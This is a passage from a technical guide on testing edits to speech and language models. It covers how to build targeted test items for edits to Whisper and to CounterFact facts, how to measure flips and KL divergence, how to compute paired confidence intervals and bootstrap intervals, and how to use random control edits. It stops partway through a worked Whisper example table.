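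Spontaneous sets also go out of date as products, callers and telephones change. Replacing the recordings keeps a set relevant but prevents comparison with earlier edits. An evaluator can keep part of the set fixed, add a dated sample of new recordings every few months, and also run the base model on each new sample.

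## Targeted tests: asking what this edit could have broken

When an edit concerns a particular phrase or name, a targeted set supplies inputs containing it, which ordinary data may lack. For example, a week of recorded meetings may not include anyone saying "thank you for watching", and a million chatbot prompts may never mention the French film actress Danielle Darrieux.

### Deriving the items

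The evaluator starts from the edit and works towards the tests in four steps:

1. Write down which parameters changed, what the edit rewarded and which output it made less likely.
2. List what else uses those parameters, such as other languages, tasks and subjects.
3. Write four kinds of item: opposite cases, where the suppressed output is correct; close neighbours, which resemble the edited inputs but fall outside the edit's scope; inputs from other languages or tasks that share the altered parts; and random unrelated inputs.
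4. Run the base model on the items, then fix the set before running the edited model.

Measurements can help with the second step. For a rank-one edit, u·k shows which inputs receive a large share of the change. For an edit to attention heads, the evaluator can mask the same heads in the base model and run it on varied recordings. Those heads probably matter for the kinds of speech whose transcripts change most.

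The table applies the third step to two edits. The speech edit comes from *Calm-Whisper*, which trained three heads in each decoder layer to return nothing for noise and music. The factual edit comes from CounterFact and changes Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English.

| Kind of item | Whisper edit | Darrieux edit |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite case | Somebody says only "so" or "thank you" | "The official language of Monaco is" |
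| Close neighbour | A quiet "yes" over an air conditioner | "The native language of Montesquieu is" |
| Shared parts | Mandarin speech; translation of Spanish speech into English | Questions in French; other facts about Darrieux |
| Random unrelated input | Recordings drawn at random from a large mixed collection | Random passages of web text |

More items can come from the training data. Wang and colleagues paired music with empty transcripts, so the list should include people talking over music. They also used recordings of busy public places, which may contain distant voices. If so, the training rewarded the model for ignoring distant speakers, and the list should include distant speakers too.

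### Opposite cases

Unedited Whisper transcribed more than half of the city noises in UrbanSound8K as "so". An edit that stops this could also make the model leave out "so" when somebody says it. If "so" makes up 1% of the words in a set of meetings and the edited model drops a fifth of them, overall WER rises by only 0.2 points. The evaluator should count how often each model transcribes "so" when it is spoken, and include recordings in which it is the only word. Such recordings are scarce, but the evaluator can make them with a text-to-speech system, as Zolkepli did for thousands of phrases.

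If an edit makes a recogniser return no text more often, any recording of real speech can test whether it now does so wrongly. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala measured the false rejection rate, the share of speech recordings that Whisper discards as containing no speech. Whisper large-v3 normally discarded 0.04% of the recordings in test-clean. When they applied their change to the activations on every input, it discarded 10.50%, and WER rose from 4.06% to 12.95%. Every word in a discarded recording counts as a deletion, so the rejections probably explain most of that rise.

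They also tried applying the change only when Whisper gave a no-speech probability of at least 5%. The model then discarded 2.86% of test-clean, the easier set, but only 1.40% of test-other. The false rejection rate counts only whole recordings that are lost, so the evaluator still has to count deletions to find single missing words.

In *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026) wanted to stop a language model from reproducing passages of its training data, such as the rest of a novel's opening sentence. Each neuron in a feed-forward layer adds aᵢvᵢ to the hidden state, where the activation aᵢ depends on the input but the output vector vᵢ does not. Their edit changes vᵢ so that the neuron contributes less to a word in the passage. The new vector applies whenever the neuron is active, so the model may also become less likely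 to produce that word in other contexts where it belongs.

To measure this, they used same-target controls, which are other contexts where the suppressed word is the correct next word. For each suppressed word, they searched about 30,000 sentences and kept up to 20 contexts in which the unedited model gave the word the highest probability. They excluded sentences that shared six consecutive tokens with the edited passage and scored only contexts where the unedited model had predicted the word correctly. Damage is the share of those predictions that the edit made wrong.

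They tested 634 passages on OLMo-7B, an open language model, and restored the original weights after each edit. A passage counted as recoverable if any of 21 attempts, using several decoding methods, came close to reproducing it. REVS is an earlier method that also edits output vectors. The last column gives the largest change in accuracy on three general tasks.

| Edit | Passages still recoverable | Same-target damage | Largest task change |
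|---|---|---|---|
| Output vector editing, up to 5 updates | 24.45% | 19.31% | 0.34 points |
| Output vector editing, up to 20 updates | 2.05% | 53.34% | 0.55 points |
| REVS | 32.02% | 4.06% | 0.20 points |
| Up to 5 updates to random neurons | 100.00% | 0.06% | 0.01 points |

With up to 20 updates, the edit nearly eliminated the passages but broke more than half of the same-target predictions. The three tasks barely detected this damage, because few of their questions depend on any one suppressed word.

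Because the test keeps only correct predictions, an edit can lower the score but not raise it, which could make any edit look harmful. Random edits broke only 0.06% of the predictions, so this bias is negligible here, though the random edits match the real ones in number and not necessarily in size. The test may understate damage more than it overstates it, because the controls are the contexts in which the unedited model was most confident, and damage is probably higher where its margin was narrower.

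The results also depend on the model. On Llama 2, REVS did more same-target damage (12.38%) than output vector editing with up to 5 updates (4.28%). A method's score on one model is therefore not evidence that it is safe on another.

For the Darrieux edit, same-target controls are sentences in which "French" is correct. A negated prompt, which reverses the meaning of the original prompt, is a harder case. After the edit, "English" is a wrong completion of "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is not", and "French" would be acceptable. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, tested nine editing methods with negated prompts. After 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 with MEMIT, the model gave the new answer to 98.2% of the ordinary prompts and 69.4% of the negated ones. They also edited the model with negated statements, such as "is not English", and then used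 the ordinary prompts. In 81.5% of cases, the model still gave the answer that the edit had denied.

A likely reason is that these methods take the key at the end of the subject's name. A language model processes text from left to right, so the key at "Darrieux" is the same whether the next words are "is" or "is not". The edit adds the same vector in both cases, and only later computation can take the "not" into account.

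Liu and colleagues' conclusion that all nine methods collapse under negation on all four datasets is too broad. On one dataset, WikiCounterfact, the edited Llama 3 models gave the new answer to only 4.2–8.2% of the negated prompts. An evaluator should also give the base model negated prompts about facts it already knows. If that model completes "is not" with "French" before the edit, it already handles negation badly, and the edit may not have caused the same mistake with "English" afterwards.

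### Close neighbours

For the Whisper edit, pairs of recordings make good neighbouring test cases. The evaluator takes a four-second clip of an air conditioner and makes a copy with a quiet "yes" mixed in. The correct transcript is empty for the first recording and "yes" for the second. If the edit has only made the model less likely to output text, it will get the spoken word wrong. The noise should come from a collection the engineers did not use for the edit.

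For factual edits, the evaluator can use the neighbouring subjects that Meng and colleagues included in CounterFact. For example, Montesquieu's native language was French, so the edited model should still output "French" when prompted for it. This test is fairly easy for a method like ROME to pass because the prompt contains a different name with a different key, so u·k is likely to be small.

Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, made the test harder by putting the edited fact before the question. The prompt becomes "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. The native language of Montesquieu is". They called the new benchmark CounterFact+. Its main score is the share of questions for which the model gives the correct answer a higher probability than the edited one. These are the results for GPT-J, a language model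 with six billion parameters:

| Version of GPT-J | CounterFact | CounterFact+ |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 83% | 63% |
| Fine-tuning of one layer, with a limit on each weight's change | 79% | 54% |
| ROME | 79% | 33% |
| MEMIT | 82% | 40% |

The unedited model also did worse on CounterFact+, probably because the prompt had just mentioned "English", so the effect of an edit is the gap between the edited and unedited models on the same test. For ROME, that gap grew from 4 points on CounterFact to 30 on CounterFact+, and for MEMIT it grew from 1 point to 23. MEMIT was the best of the three methods on CounterFact, but the simple fine-tuning baseline was best on CounterFact+. However, fine-tuning does worse than ROME and MEMIT on reworded versions of the edited fact.

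Mentioning the edited subject can change a model's answers to unrelated questions. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues used the ROME editing method to make a small language model place the Louvre in Rome. When the prompt mentioned the Louvre, the edited model also completed "Obama was born in" with "Rome". The edit also raised the scores of related words such as "Vatican", which a test comparing only "Paris" and "Rome" would not detect.

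This probably happens because the edit adds its full vector wherever the subject's name appears, and the attention layers can then carry it to later text. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) supports this kind of explanation. It argues that ROME and MEMIT leave the original fact in place and redirect attention so that the model doesn't retrieve it. A single sparse mask, trained on a small set of edits, restored the original fact for more than 70% of edits outside that set. If so many edits share a mechanism, a test that exposes one edit may well expose others.

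This matters for chatbots because a name the user mentions once stays in the context for the rest of the conversation. CounterFact+ uses two-sentence prompts, but a targeted set can use longer conversations that mention Darrieux, change the subject for several turns and then ask about Montesquieu.

### Other languages and tasks

*Calm-Whisper* edits self-attention heads that read the tokens the decoder has already received, including the markers that set the language and choose between transcription and translation. Whisper uses these heads for every language and both tasks, but the edit's training data contained no speech, so each language and task needs its own test items. If the budget covers only a few languages, the evaluator should include some that Whisper already performs poorly on, because its decision margins are probably narrower in those languages.

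For example, the steering experiment by Aparin and colleagues harmed Mandarin far more than English. The experiment left Whisper's weights unchanged, so its figures don't estimate the damage from a weight edit. But it intervened at layer 32, the last encoder layer, which processes speech in every language.

They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites each hidden state as a longer list of features, most of them zero, and then reconstructs the hidden state from that list. In this case, it turned 1,280 numbers into 10,240 features, of which 50 were active at a time. The researchers trained a classifier on these features to tell non-speech clips that caused hallucinations from clips that did not. They then chose the ten features with the most influence on the classifier and shifted them:

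z′ = z + α s ⊙ z̄.

Here z holds the original features and z̄ holds their averages. The vector s contains +1 or −1 for each of the ten chosen features, whichever points away from hallucination, and 0 for the rest. ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and α was 5. The autoencoder turned z′ back into a hidden state, which replaced the original one.

In the results below, FLEURS supplies read sentences in both English and Chinese, so the two columns differ mainly in language.

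| Whisper large-v3 | Hallucination rate on UrbanSound8K | WER on test-clean | WER on English FLEURS | CER on Chinese FLEURS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.98% | 2.11% | 5.75% | 9.29% |
| Steered at layer 32 | 30.68% | 2.38% | 6.55% | 42.87% |
| Steered at layers 26 and 32 (α = 3.5) | 19.88% | 3.70% | 8.73% | 59.92% |

Steering at layer 32 removed about two thirds of the hallucinations and raised the word error rate by less than one point on each English set, but it more than quadrupled the character error rate on Chinese.

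The autoencoder came from *AudioSAE* (2026), which trained such networks on about 2,800 hours of speech, music and environmental sound. Aparin and colleagues believe the autoencoder was not trained on Chinese. Autoencoders tend to reconstruct unfamiliar inputs poorly, so Chinese speech could lose information even without steering. Steering could also do damage, because the ten features might carry information that Whisper needs for Chinese.

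To separate these causes, the evaluator needs a control that runs the autoencoder with α set to zero. The difference between the original model and this control is the effect of reconstruction, and the difference between the control and the steered model is the effect of steering. Aparin and colleagues ran the control but reported it only as an average over encoder layers. On Chinese FLEURS, the average CER was 19.09%, about ten points above the original model's, so reconstruction alone harms performance on Chinese.

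That average can't be used to work out how much of the damage at layer 32 came from reconstruction. The unsteered autoencoder had an average WER of 6.55% on test-clean, much worse than the 2.38% of the model steered at layer 32, so layer 32 is not typical. Reconstruction there might account for most of the damage to Chinese or only a little.

When layer 32 was steered directly, without the autoencoder, CER on Chinese FLEURS fell to 5.62%, though on AISHELL-1, the other Chinese set, it rose from 10.54% to 14.21%. This fits the idea that the autoencoder caused much of the damage. But direct steering was also far less effective, leaving the hallucination rate at 90.21%, so it may have been too weak to do the same harm.

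Weight edits can need a similar control. If an engineer merges an adapter and converts the model to a lower precision, the evaluator should test the converted model without the adapter. Otherwise, damage from the conversion could look like damage from the edit.

For the Darrieux edit, the shared parts include everything the model does with her name, because the edit adds nearly the full vector to any prompt that mentions her. The evaluator should therefore ask where she was born, what her profession was and which films she made. The evaluator should also ask about her in French and have the model translate a paragraph about her, to see whether the inserted fact appears unprompted.

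### Random unrelated inputs

Random inputs test the assumption behind the other three kinds of item, that the damage stays close to the edit. If random items change as often as close neighbours do, the damage is broad, and testing more neighbours won't show its full extent.

Hakimi and colleagues found that one version of their method did better on random inputs and another did better on same-target controls. The first suppressed the word directly. The second promoted the model's next most likely word instead, and did less than half as much same-target damage (8.96% compared with 19.31%). But on random inputs, the second changed the model's next-word probabilities about 15 times as much, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard way to compare two distributions). Which version is safer depends on whether users are more likely to need the suppressed words or to notice small changes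 everywhere.

For speech, the evaluator can run both models on thousands of untranscribed recordings and listen only to those where the transcripts differ. Random items for the Darrieux edit don't need reference answers either, because any change in the output is a side effect.

### Damage nobody thought of

A targeted test can find only the kinds of damage that somebody thought to look for. CounterFact appeared in February 2022, but Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues didn't publish the version that puts the edited fact first until May 2023. They found the problem by inspecting individual failures by hand, which they acknowledge is slow and doesn't scale. Before that version came out, a method could have the fault and still score almost as well on CounterFact as the unedited model.

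Evaluators can reduce this risk by asking someone who did not make the edit to write some of the items. They can also compare the two models' outputs on spontaneous recordings or real prompts and look into any difference they can't explain. If the edited Whisper dropped house numbers, for example, the next version of the targeted set should include addresses, dates and telephone numbers.

The score on a targeted set also does not measure how often users will encounter a failure. An edited model might fail on 20% of recordings in which the speaker says only "so", but such recordings might make up one call in ten thousand. To estimate the harm, the evaluator has to combine the failure rate with how often that input occurs in real use and how serious each failure is.

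Engineers will use the failures to improve the edit, perhaps by adding spoken phrases to the training data. The items they used then belong to the probe set, so the evaluator should withhold some items of each kind from the engineers, with different speakers, names and noises, for the final comparison.

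## Comparing the two models: measures, sampling error and control edits

Running a test set through the original and edited models gives two outputs for every item. To judge the edit's effects, the evaluator needs a measure of the difference between the outputs, an estimate of how much of that difference is due to chance, and some idea of what another edit of the same size would have done.

### Flips, probabilities and overlap

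If the test has reference answers, the evaluator can sort the items by which model got them right. Suppose 1,000 questions come out like this:

| | Edited model right | Edited model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Base model right | 770 | 40 |
| Base model wrong | 30 | 160 |

The base model scores 81.0% and the edited model 80.0%. The one-point drop is the net result of 70 flips, with 40 answers changing from right to wrong and 30 from wrong to right. For a recogniser, the evaluator can count how many clips have more errors after the edit and how many have fewer.

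In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) compared quantised language models with the originals by counting flips, which are answers that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Across six quantisation methods and seven tasks, accuracy changed by no more than about 2%, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped. Gains and losses nearly cancelled because models tend to be less sure of their wrong answers, so those change more easily. On MMLU, storing one Llama 2 model's weights in 4 bits changed 5.0% of its right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones, and some of the changed wrong answers became right. An evaluator looking for side effects should also record changes from one wrong answer to another, which Dutta and colleagues did not count and which would have raised their MMLU figures by 43%.

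A flip appears only when the output changes. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence also registers smaller shifts in the probabilities. If p(v) is the base model's probability for token v and q(v) is the edited model's,

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(v) log(p(v) / q(v)).

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and has no upper limit. Suppose that after "The native language of Montesquieu is", the base model gives "French" a probability of 0.7, "English" 0.2 and everything else 0.1. The edited model gives them 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. With natural logarithms, the KL divergence is 0.7 log(0.7/0.5) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.4), or about 0.097. Both models answer "French", so there is no flip, but "English" has become twice as likely.

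Top-k overlap is the share of the base model's k most likely tokens that are also among the edited model's k most likely. In the example, top-1 overlap is 100%. If one of the base model's five most likely tokens dropped out of the edited model's top five, top-5 overlap would be 80%. Neither overlap nor KL divergence needs a reference answer.

To compare probabilities over a whole answer or transcript, the evaluator has to give both models the same preceding text at every step. Otherwise, after the first changed token, the probabilities differ partly because the preceding text differs.

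Small divergences are also easy to miscalculate. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) reports that the standard routine in PyTorch, a machine-learning library, is least reliable for models closest to the original. In a comparison of two ways of running the same model, the routine's result was off by more than 600% at two of three numerical precisions. A calculation from the models' raw scores was within 0.05%.

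KL divergence is also hard to convert into a number of changed outputs. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) compares it with total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability (0.2 in the Montesquieu example). Across 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models, the share of positions where the most likely token changed was typically 1.05 times the total variation. That share was also roughly proportional to the square root of KL, but the factor varied fourfold between models and kinds of text.

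The square root appears because a small change of size ε shifts decision margins in proportion to ε but raises KL divergence in proportion to ε². Halving the KL divergence therefore removes only about 30% of the changed tokens. Because the factor varies, a KL divergence of 0.05 on arithmetic problems doesn't imply the same number of changes as 0.05 on encyclopedia text. Felicio tested mainly quantisation and pruning, and warns that the results may not hold for adapters or fine-tuning.

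### How much the choice of score matters

Liu and colleagues' paper on edit locality tested whether common scores change when an edit disturbs more of a model. They used MEMIT to make 2,000 edits to Llama 3 in one batch, with facts from a version of CounterFact. They varied λ, the penalty for disturbing other knowledge, over a 10,000-fold range, then asked the edited models questions unrelated to the edits.

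Two of the scores in the table use reference answers. Exact match requires the model to output the reference answer word for word, while the contrastive score requires only that the true answer be more probable than the inserted one. The other two scores compare the edited model with the base model at the last token of the question, where the models predict the first token of the answer.

| Penalty λ | Exact match | Contrastive score | KL divergence | Top-1 overlap |
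|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 21.3% | 89.3% | 0 | 100% |
| 1,500,000 | 22.2% | 89.7% | 0.015 | 95.4% |
| 150,000 | 23.8% | 89.2% | 0.127 | 86.5% |
| 15,000 (the usual setting) | 23.4% | 87.7% | 0.431 | 76.8% |
| 1,500 | 23.1% | 87.2% | 0.539 | 74.3% |
| 150 | 23.0% | 87.1% | 0.552 | 74.1% |

The contrastive score stayed between 87.1% and 89.7%, while top-1 overlap fell from 95.4% to 74.1%. At the weakest penalty, the edited model's most likely token differed from the unedited model's for about a quarter of the unrelated questions, but its contrastive score was only 2.2 points lower.

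One reason is that the references often don't match the model's answers before the edit. Liu and colleagues used GPT-5 nano as a judge, and it rated Llama 3's own answers as consistent with the reference for only 51% of the questions. On the rest, the unedited model still had a contrastive score of 81.2%, because the score only requires the reference to rank above one alternative.

Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment on ZsRE, a set of factual questions without inserted falsehoods. They replaced the contrastive score with token accuracy, the share of reference-answer tokens that the model ranks first given the earlier ones. Every edited version scored higher than the unedited model's 38.5%, even though top-1 overlap fell as low as 29.4%. The edits may have taught the model to give short answers like those in the references. Someone who measured only token accuracy would have concluded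 that the edits did no harm.

The choice of score also affected the ranking of editing methods. Liu and colleagues ranked ten methods on both datasets and used Kendall's τ to measure how closely the rankings agreed. τ is 1 if two rankings are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. The average τ was 0.10 for the reference-based scores and 0.82 for KL divergence and the overlap scores.

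These results are a good argument for comparing the edited model with the base model, but they overstate the weakness of reference-based scores. The τ of 0.10 is low partly because it compares a ranking by the contrastive score on one dataset with a ranking by token accuracy on the other. Exact match, which was available on both, had a τ of 0.28. Even on Llama 3, the contrastive score mostly fell in the right order as the penalty weakened, though not by much. It fell much further on two other models, from 77.8% to 68.4% on GPT2-XL and from 85.5% to 68.5% on Qwen2.5.

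The study also uses the strength of the penalty as its reference measure. The penalty directly limits how much the edit disturbs a sample of keys inside the model, so the experiment shows that KL and overlap follow internal disturbance, but not that they measure harm to users. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that penalty strength doesn't fully determine locality, and that reading one token position misses changes later in the answer. Reading one position can also register harmless changes, since a model that switches from "Massachusetts Institute of Technology" to "MIT" has changed its first token but not its answer.

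A method can also get an excellent distance score by hardly editing the model. WISE, one of the ten methods, had a top-1 overlap of 97.7% on CounterFact, but only 18.0% of its edits succeeded. Evaluators should therefore compare the side effects of edits that fix the target fault about equally well.

### Change is not the same as harm

A quantised model's distance from the original can be a poor guide to its quality. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) examines whether KL divergence could help people choose among quantised versions of a model. Across 28 versions of a Qwen model, higher KL went with lower benchmark scores (a rank correlation of −0.72), but among the 17 versions closest to the original, the correlation was 0.00. For a second model, Devstral, the correlation was −0.86 across 41 versions and −0.24 among the closest 16.

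Nikolić and colleagues chose the boundary of the "closest" group as a point below which the correlation was no longer significant, so the disappearance is partly a matter of definition. Still, they found the same pattern with 14 variants of the distance measures, and a simple identity helps to explain it. If V of N answers flip and a share f of the flips are improvements,

edited score = base score + V(2f − 1) / N.

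In the example of 1,000 questions, V is 70 and f is 30/70, which gives the loss of one point. KL divergence predicted V fairly well but f only weakly and inconsistently. Felicio reports that two pruned versions of a Gemma model had the same KL divergence on a set of arithmetic problems and nearly the same rate of changed tokens, but one lost 33.3 points of accuracy and the other gained 4.8.

A very small divergence is more informative. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) added increasing amounts of disturbance to language models and found that accuracy on five kinds of task held steady while KL stayed below 0.01. Higher divergences did not always come with lower accuracy.

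Even an average KL divergence below 0.01 can't rule out a narrow failure after a weight edit. If one prompt in a thousand has a KL divergence of 5 and the rest have almost none, the average is about 0.005. A low average on a broad sample is evidence against broad damage. To find narrow failures, it helps to read or listen to the items with the largest individual values.

### The uncertainty in a paired comparison

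A different set of questions would have given a different result, so the evaluator needs a confidence interval around the one-point loss. Because both models answered the same questions, the interval is narrower than it would be for two separate samples. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) shows how to use this pairing for language models.

Score each question −1 if it goes from right to wrong, +1 if it goes from wrong to right, and 0 if neither happens. If b questions get worse and c get better out of n, the mean change is (c − b)/n, and its standard error is

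√[((b + c)/n − ((b − c)/n)²) / n].

With b = 40, c = 30 and n = 1,000, the change is −1.0 point and the standard error is 0.84 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about −2.6 to +0.6 points. Ignoring the pairing and treating 81.0% and 80.0% as independent scores would give an interval more than twice as wide, from about −4.5 to +2.5 points.

To test for a loss, Kübler and colleagues look only at the flips. If the edit did no net harm, each flip would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain. The chance of at least 40 losses in 70 flips would then be about 14%, so the loss is not significant at the usual 5% level. But the data are also compatible with a loss of 2.6 points, so the test was too small to show whether the edit is harmless.

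The number of flipped answers alone doesn't show whether a model has become less accurate. Kübler and colleagues tested compressed versions of Llama 3.1 on 25,282 questions. One version flipped 8.71% of the answers with no measurable loss of accuracy, while another flipped 9.03% and lost 0.79 percentage points of accuracy, far more than chance would explain.

A small targeted set can miss rare failures. If an edited recogniser transcribes all 100 recordings in which somebody says only "so", its true failure rate could still be about 3%. When there are no failures in n independent trials, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/n.

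### Tolerance margins and sample size

To show that an edit is acceptable, the evaluator has to reverse the usual test by assuming that the loss is at least as large as the tolerance margin unless the data rule that out. In practice, the evaluator calculates the largest loss compatible with the results and checks that it is below the margin.

For a one-sided 5% test, that limit is the observed loss plus 1.645 standard errors, or about 2.4 points in the example. The edit would pass with a margin of 3 points but not 1 or 2. Failing doesn't prove that the loss exceeds the margin, because a larger test set might rule out a loss that large.

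A loss can also be both statistically significant and acceptable. When Kübler and colleagues stored a larger Llama model's intermediate attention results in 8 bits, accuracy fell by 0.29 points, with a standard error of 0.14. The loss was significant in their pooled test, but its upper confidence limit is only about 0.5 points, which would pass a one-point margin.

The number of items needed depends on the margin m and the flip rate F. If the edit truly causes no net loss, an evaluator who wants an 80% chance of passing it needs about

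n = (1.645 + 0.842)² F / m²

items, where 0.842 comes from the 80%. At the example's flip rate of 7% and a margin of one point, that is about 4,330 questions, more than four times as many as in the example.

| Flip rate | Items for a margin of 1 point | Items for a margin of 0.5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1,240 | 4,950 |
| 7% | 4,330 | 17,310 |
| 13% | 8,040 | 32,150 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of items needed. If the true loss is half a point, showing that it is below one point also takes about 17,300 items at a 7% flip rate, because the true loss is only half a point below the margin.

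Evaluators can run fewer questions by leaving out those that almost never flip. Kübler and colleagues ran the unedited model ten times with some randomness in its outputs and removed the questions it always got right or always got wrong. This cut one benchmark from 12,032 questions to 6,807 but kept 1,662 of the 1,864 flips that one compressed version caused. The evaluator then has to convert the loss back to the scale of the full set before applying the margin. Removing these questions is riskier for edits than for compression, because an edit may consistently shift the answers to questions that random variation never affects.

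The margin should reflect how much an error harms the people who use the system. An evaluator who sets it after seeing the scores can make almost any edit pass. For speech, it helps to state the margin both in points and as a relative increase, because half a point means nearly a quarter more errors on a test set where the base model has a WER of 2.1%.

### Intervals for word error rate

The formula for right and wrong answers doesn't work for WER, because each clip can have several errors and clips differ in length. Errors also cluster by speaker. If an edit makes the model worse at transcribing one person's accent, it may add errors to every clip of that person, so a hundred clips from one speaker contain less information than a hundred clips from a hundred speakers.

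The bootstrap deals with this by drawing new test sets from the old one. Liu and Peng (2019), in *Statistical Testing on ASR Performance via Blockwise Bootstrap*, recommend drawing whole speakers or conversations instead of single clips:

1. For each clip, record the number of reference words m, the base model's errors e and the edited model's errors e′.
2. Group the clips into blocks, such as all the clips from one speaker.
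3. Draw as many blocks as there are in the test set, with replacement, so that one speaker may appear twice and another not at all.
4. Calculate the change in WER, Σ(e′ − e) / Σm, over the clips in those blocks.
5. Repeat the draw thousands of times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Each time a clip is drawn, both models' errors on it are included, which preserves the pairing. The same draws can also produce separate intervals for deletions and insertions. The evaluator should check whether a few runaway transcripts account for most of the total.

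Liu and Peng compared two speech recognisers on 25,741 AMI utterances in 135 blocks, one for each speaker in each meeting. The second recogniser's WER was 1.80 points lower. Resampling single utterances gave an interval of 1.67 to 1.94 points, and resampling blocks gave 1.51 to 2.09, about twice as wide. Both intervals exclude zero, but if the improvement had been only 0.2 points, the wider one might have included it.

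In simulations with strongly correlated errors within blocks of 30 utterances, the nominal 95% interval contained the true difference only 41.2% of the time when computed from single utterances, compared with 95.9% when computed from whole blocks. The blocks used for AMI may still have been too small, because the same people often took part in several meetings. Drawing whole groups of participants would have been safer but would have left fewer blocks.

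This matters for LibriSpeech test-clean, which has about 50,000 words but only 40 speakers. The 0.07-point rise in *Calm-Whisper* is about 35 extra errors. The block interval would be narrow if these errors were spread evenly over the speakers, and much wider if two or three speakers accounted for most of them. When recordings have no speaker labels, the evaluator can estimate which ones belong together, as *Modeling Dependent Structure for Utterances in ASR Evaluation* (2022) does.

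Text data also has clusters, so ten rewordings of one question about Montesquieu should form one block. None of these intervals accounts for the randomness in training an edit. To judge a training recipe rather than one finished model, the evaluator has to train the edit several times and compare the results.

### Running the unedited model again

An interval can show that the two models differ by more than the choice of questions would explain, but it doesn't show why. The simplest control is a second run of the base model.

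Kübler and colleagues repeated exactly the same test on unedited Llama 3.1, and 1.31% of the answers flipped. Changing the serving software, the number of processors or the type of processor flipped 2.4–2.8% of the answers. The model used greedy decoding, but small rounding differences can decide between two tokens with nearly equal scores. Net accuracy changed by no more than 0.14 points in any of these runs.

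In the example with 70 flips in 1,000, perhaps a dozen could therefore have happened without the edit. The evaluator shouldn't simply subtract them, because some fragile questions might flip for either reason. But if an edited model flips 1.5% of the answers and a rerun flips 1.3%, there is little sign that the edit had any effect on that set.

### Matched random edits

A matched random edit shows what changing the weights by the same amount as the real edit tends to do. For a rank-one update, the evaluator can replace r and u with random vectors of the same norms and add the resulting update to the same matrix. If the random edit also fixes the target fault, the fix probably doesn't depend on the reasoning behind the real edit. If the random edit causes less damage than the real one, some of the real edit's damage comes from its direction.

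A single random edit may be unusually harmless or harmful. With 19 random edits, the evaluator can rank the real edit among all 20. If the real edit were no different from the random ones, it would have a 5% chance of ranking worst.

However, edits of equal size can cause different amounts of disturbance. In the earlier two-coordinate example, the edit chosen to minimise disturbance on its sample caused a disturbance of 0.0099 there and 0.98 on the new inputs. A random edit of the same size would average about 0.50 on the sample and 0.98 on the new inputs. The real edit therefore disturbs the sample about 50 times less than the random one does, but disturbs the new inputs just as much.

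The evaluator can therefore add a second random control and scale it down until it disturbs the clean set as much as the real edit does. In the example, that random edit would disturb the new inputs by only about 0.02, compared with 0.98 for the real one. This comparison tests whether the edit has moved its damage to inputs that the clean set doesn't cover.

In *PAWP-TTS*, Paudel (2026) shows how a random control can change how a result is interpreted. PAWP-TTS is a text-to-speech model for English and Nepali with about 1.5 million parameters. Paudel chose the settings for each edit on validation data and then ran one final test on 300 sentences per language. The main measure was the phoneme error rate, which applies the WER formula to speech sounds.

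The model made the pauses between words too short. A rank-one edit to 96 weights lengthened the pauses by 1.001 frames of 10 milliseconds and the other sounds by only 0.037 frames. The edit looks very precise when judged by these durations, but the phoneme error rate in Nepali was 4.93% after it and 4.84% after a random edit of the same size in the same place.

Paudel traced this to the model making speech sounds of every class too short, by about 7% overall. The random edit happened to lengthen everything slightly. Adding one constant to all the predicted durations lowered the Nepali error rate from 4.74% to 4.51% without a significant change in English. The paper elsewhere gives the unedited model's rate as 5.04%, so this result isn't directly comparable with the 4.93% and 4.84%. Still, without the random control, the pause edit might have seemed responsible for an improvement that almost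 any lengthening would have produced.

Another rank-one edit reduced the confusion it targeted, between "b" and "w" sounds, but raised the overall phoneme error rate in both languages. Most of this confusion was not real, because outdated pronunciation labels had caused 65 of the 72 errors. For a third edit, Paudel ran the same measurement on recordings of Nepali speakers and found that they made the supposed mistake in 56 of 62 cases. In speech recognition, the equivalent check is to listen to the supposedly silent clips and confirm that they contain no speech.

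One researcher produced PAWP-TTS, using an AI agent to help design and run the editing experiments. The model is about a thousandth the size of large Whisper, so its error rates are weak evidence about larger models, but the controls would work the same way on them.

### Ordinary fine-tuning

A specialised editing method also needs a comparison with ordinary training of the same parameters. When Paudel trained the 96 pause weights by gradient descent, the model's phoneme error rate was 5.55%, worse than with either the computed edit or the random one.

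The comparison is fair only if the fine-tuning is done well. Xiong, Tan and Chen studied why fine-tuning had done badly in earlier tests of editing long passages of text (*Is Fine-Tuning an Effective Solution?*, 2025). They varied which output tokens counted in training, which layers and components changed, and whether the prompts used the model's chat format. On Llama 3, the similarity between the model's answer and the intended one was 40.31 for a previously published version of fine-tuning and 99.95 for their best version. AnyEdit, the strongest specialised method, scored 99.79.

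Their version of fine-tuning also had the best overall similarity score in that test, but its locality, the similarity between the edited and unedited models' outputs on unrelated material, was 81.11, compared with 86.24 for AnyEdit. The overall score averages locality with success on the original and reworded questions, and fine-tuning did much better on the reworded ones. An evaluator concerned with side effects would need to compare locality separately, and could stop the fine-tuning earlier to see whether AnyEdit still has better locality when both methods succeed equally often.

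## Worked example: stopping Whisper from writing over silence

Zolkepli tested Whisper large-v3 and malaysian-v2, a version of Whisper that Mesolitica fine-tuned for Malay. Both had a WER of 3.5% on LibriSpeech test-clean, which is clean read English, but their scores on other recordings were far apart. The table also includes large-v2, the base model for malaysian-v2.

| Test | large-v3 | malaysian-v2 | large-v2 |
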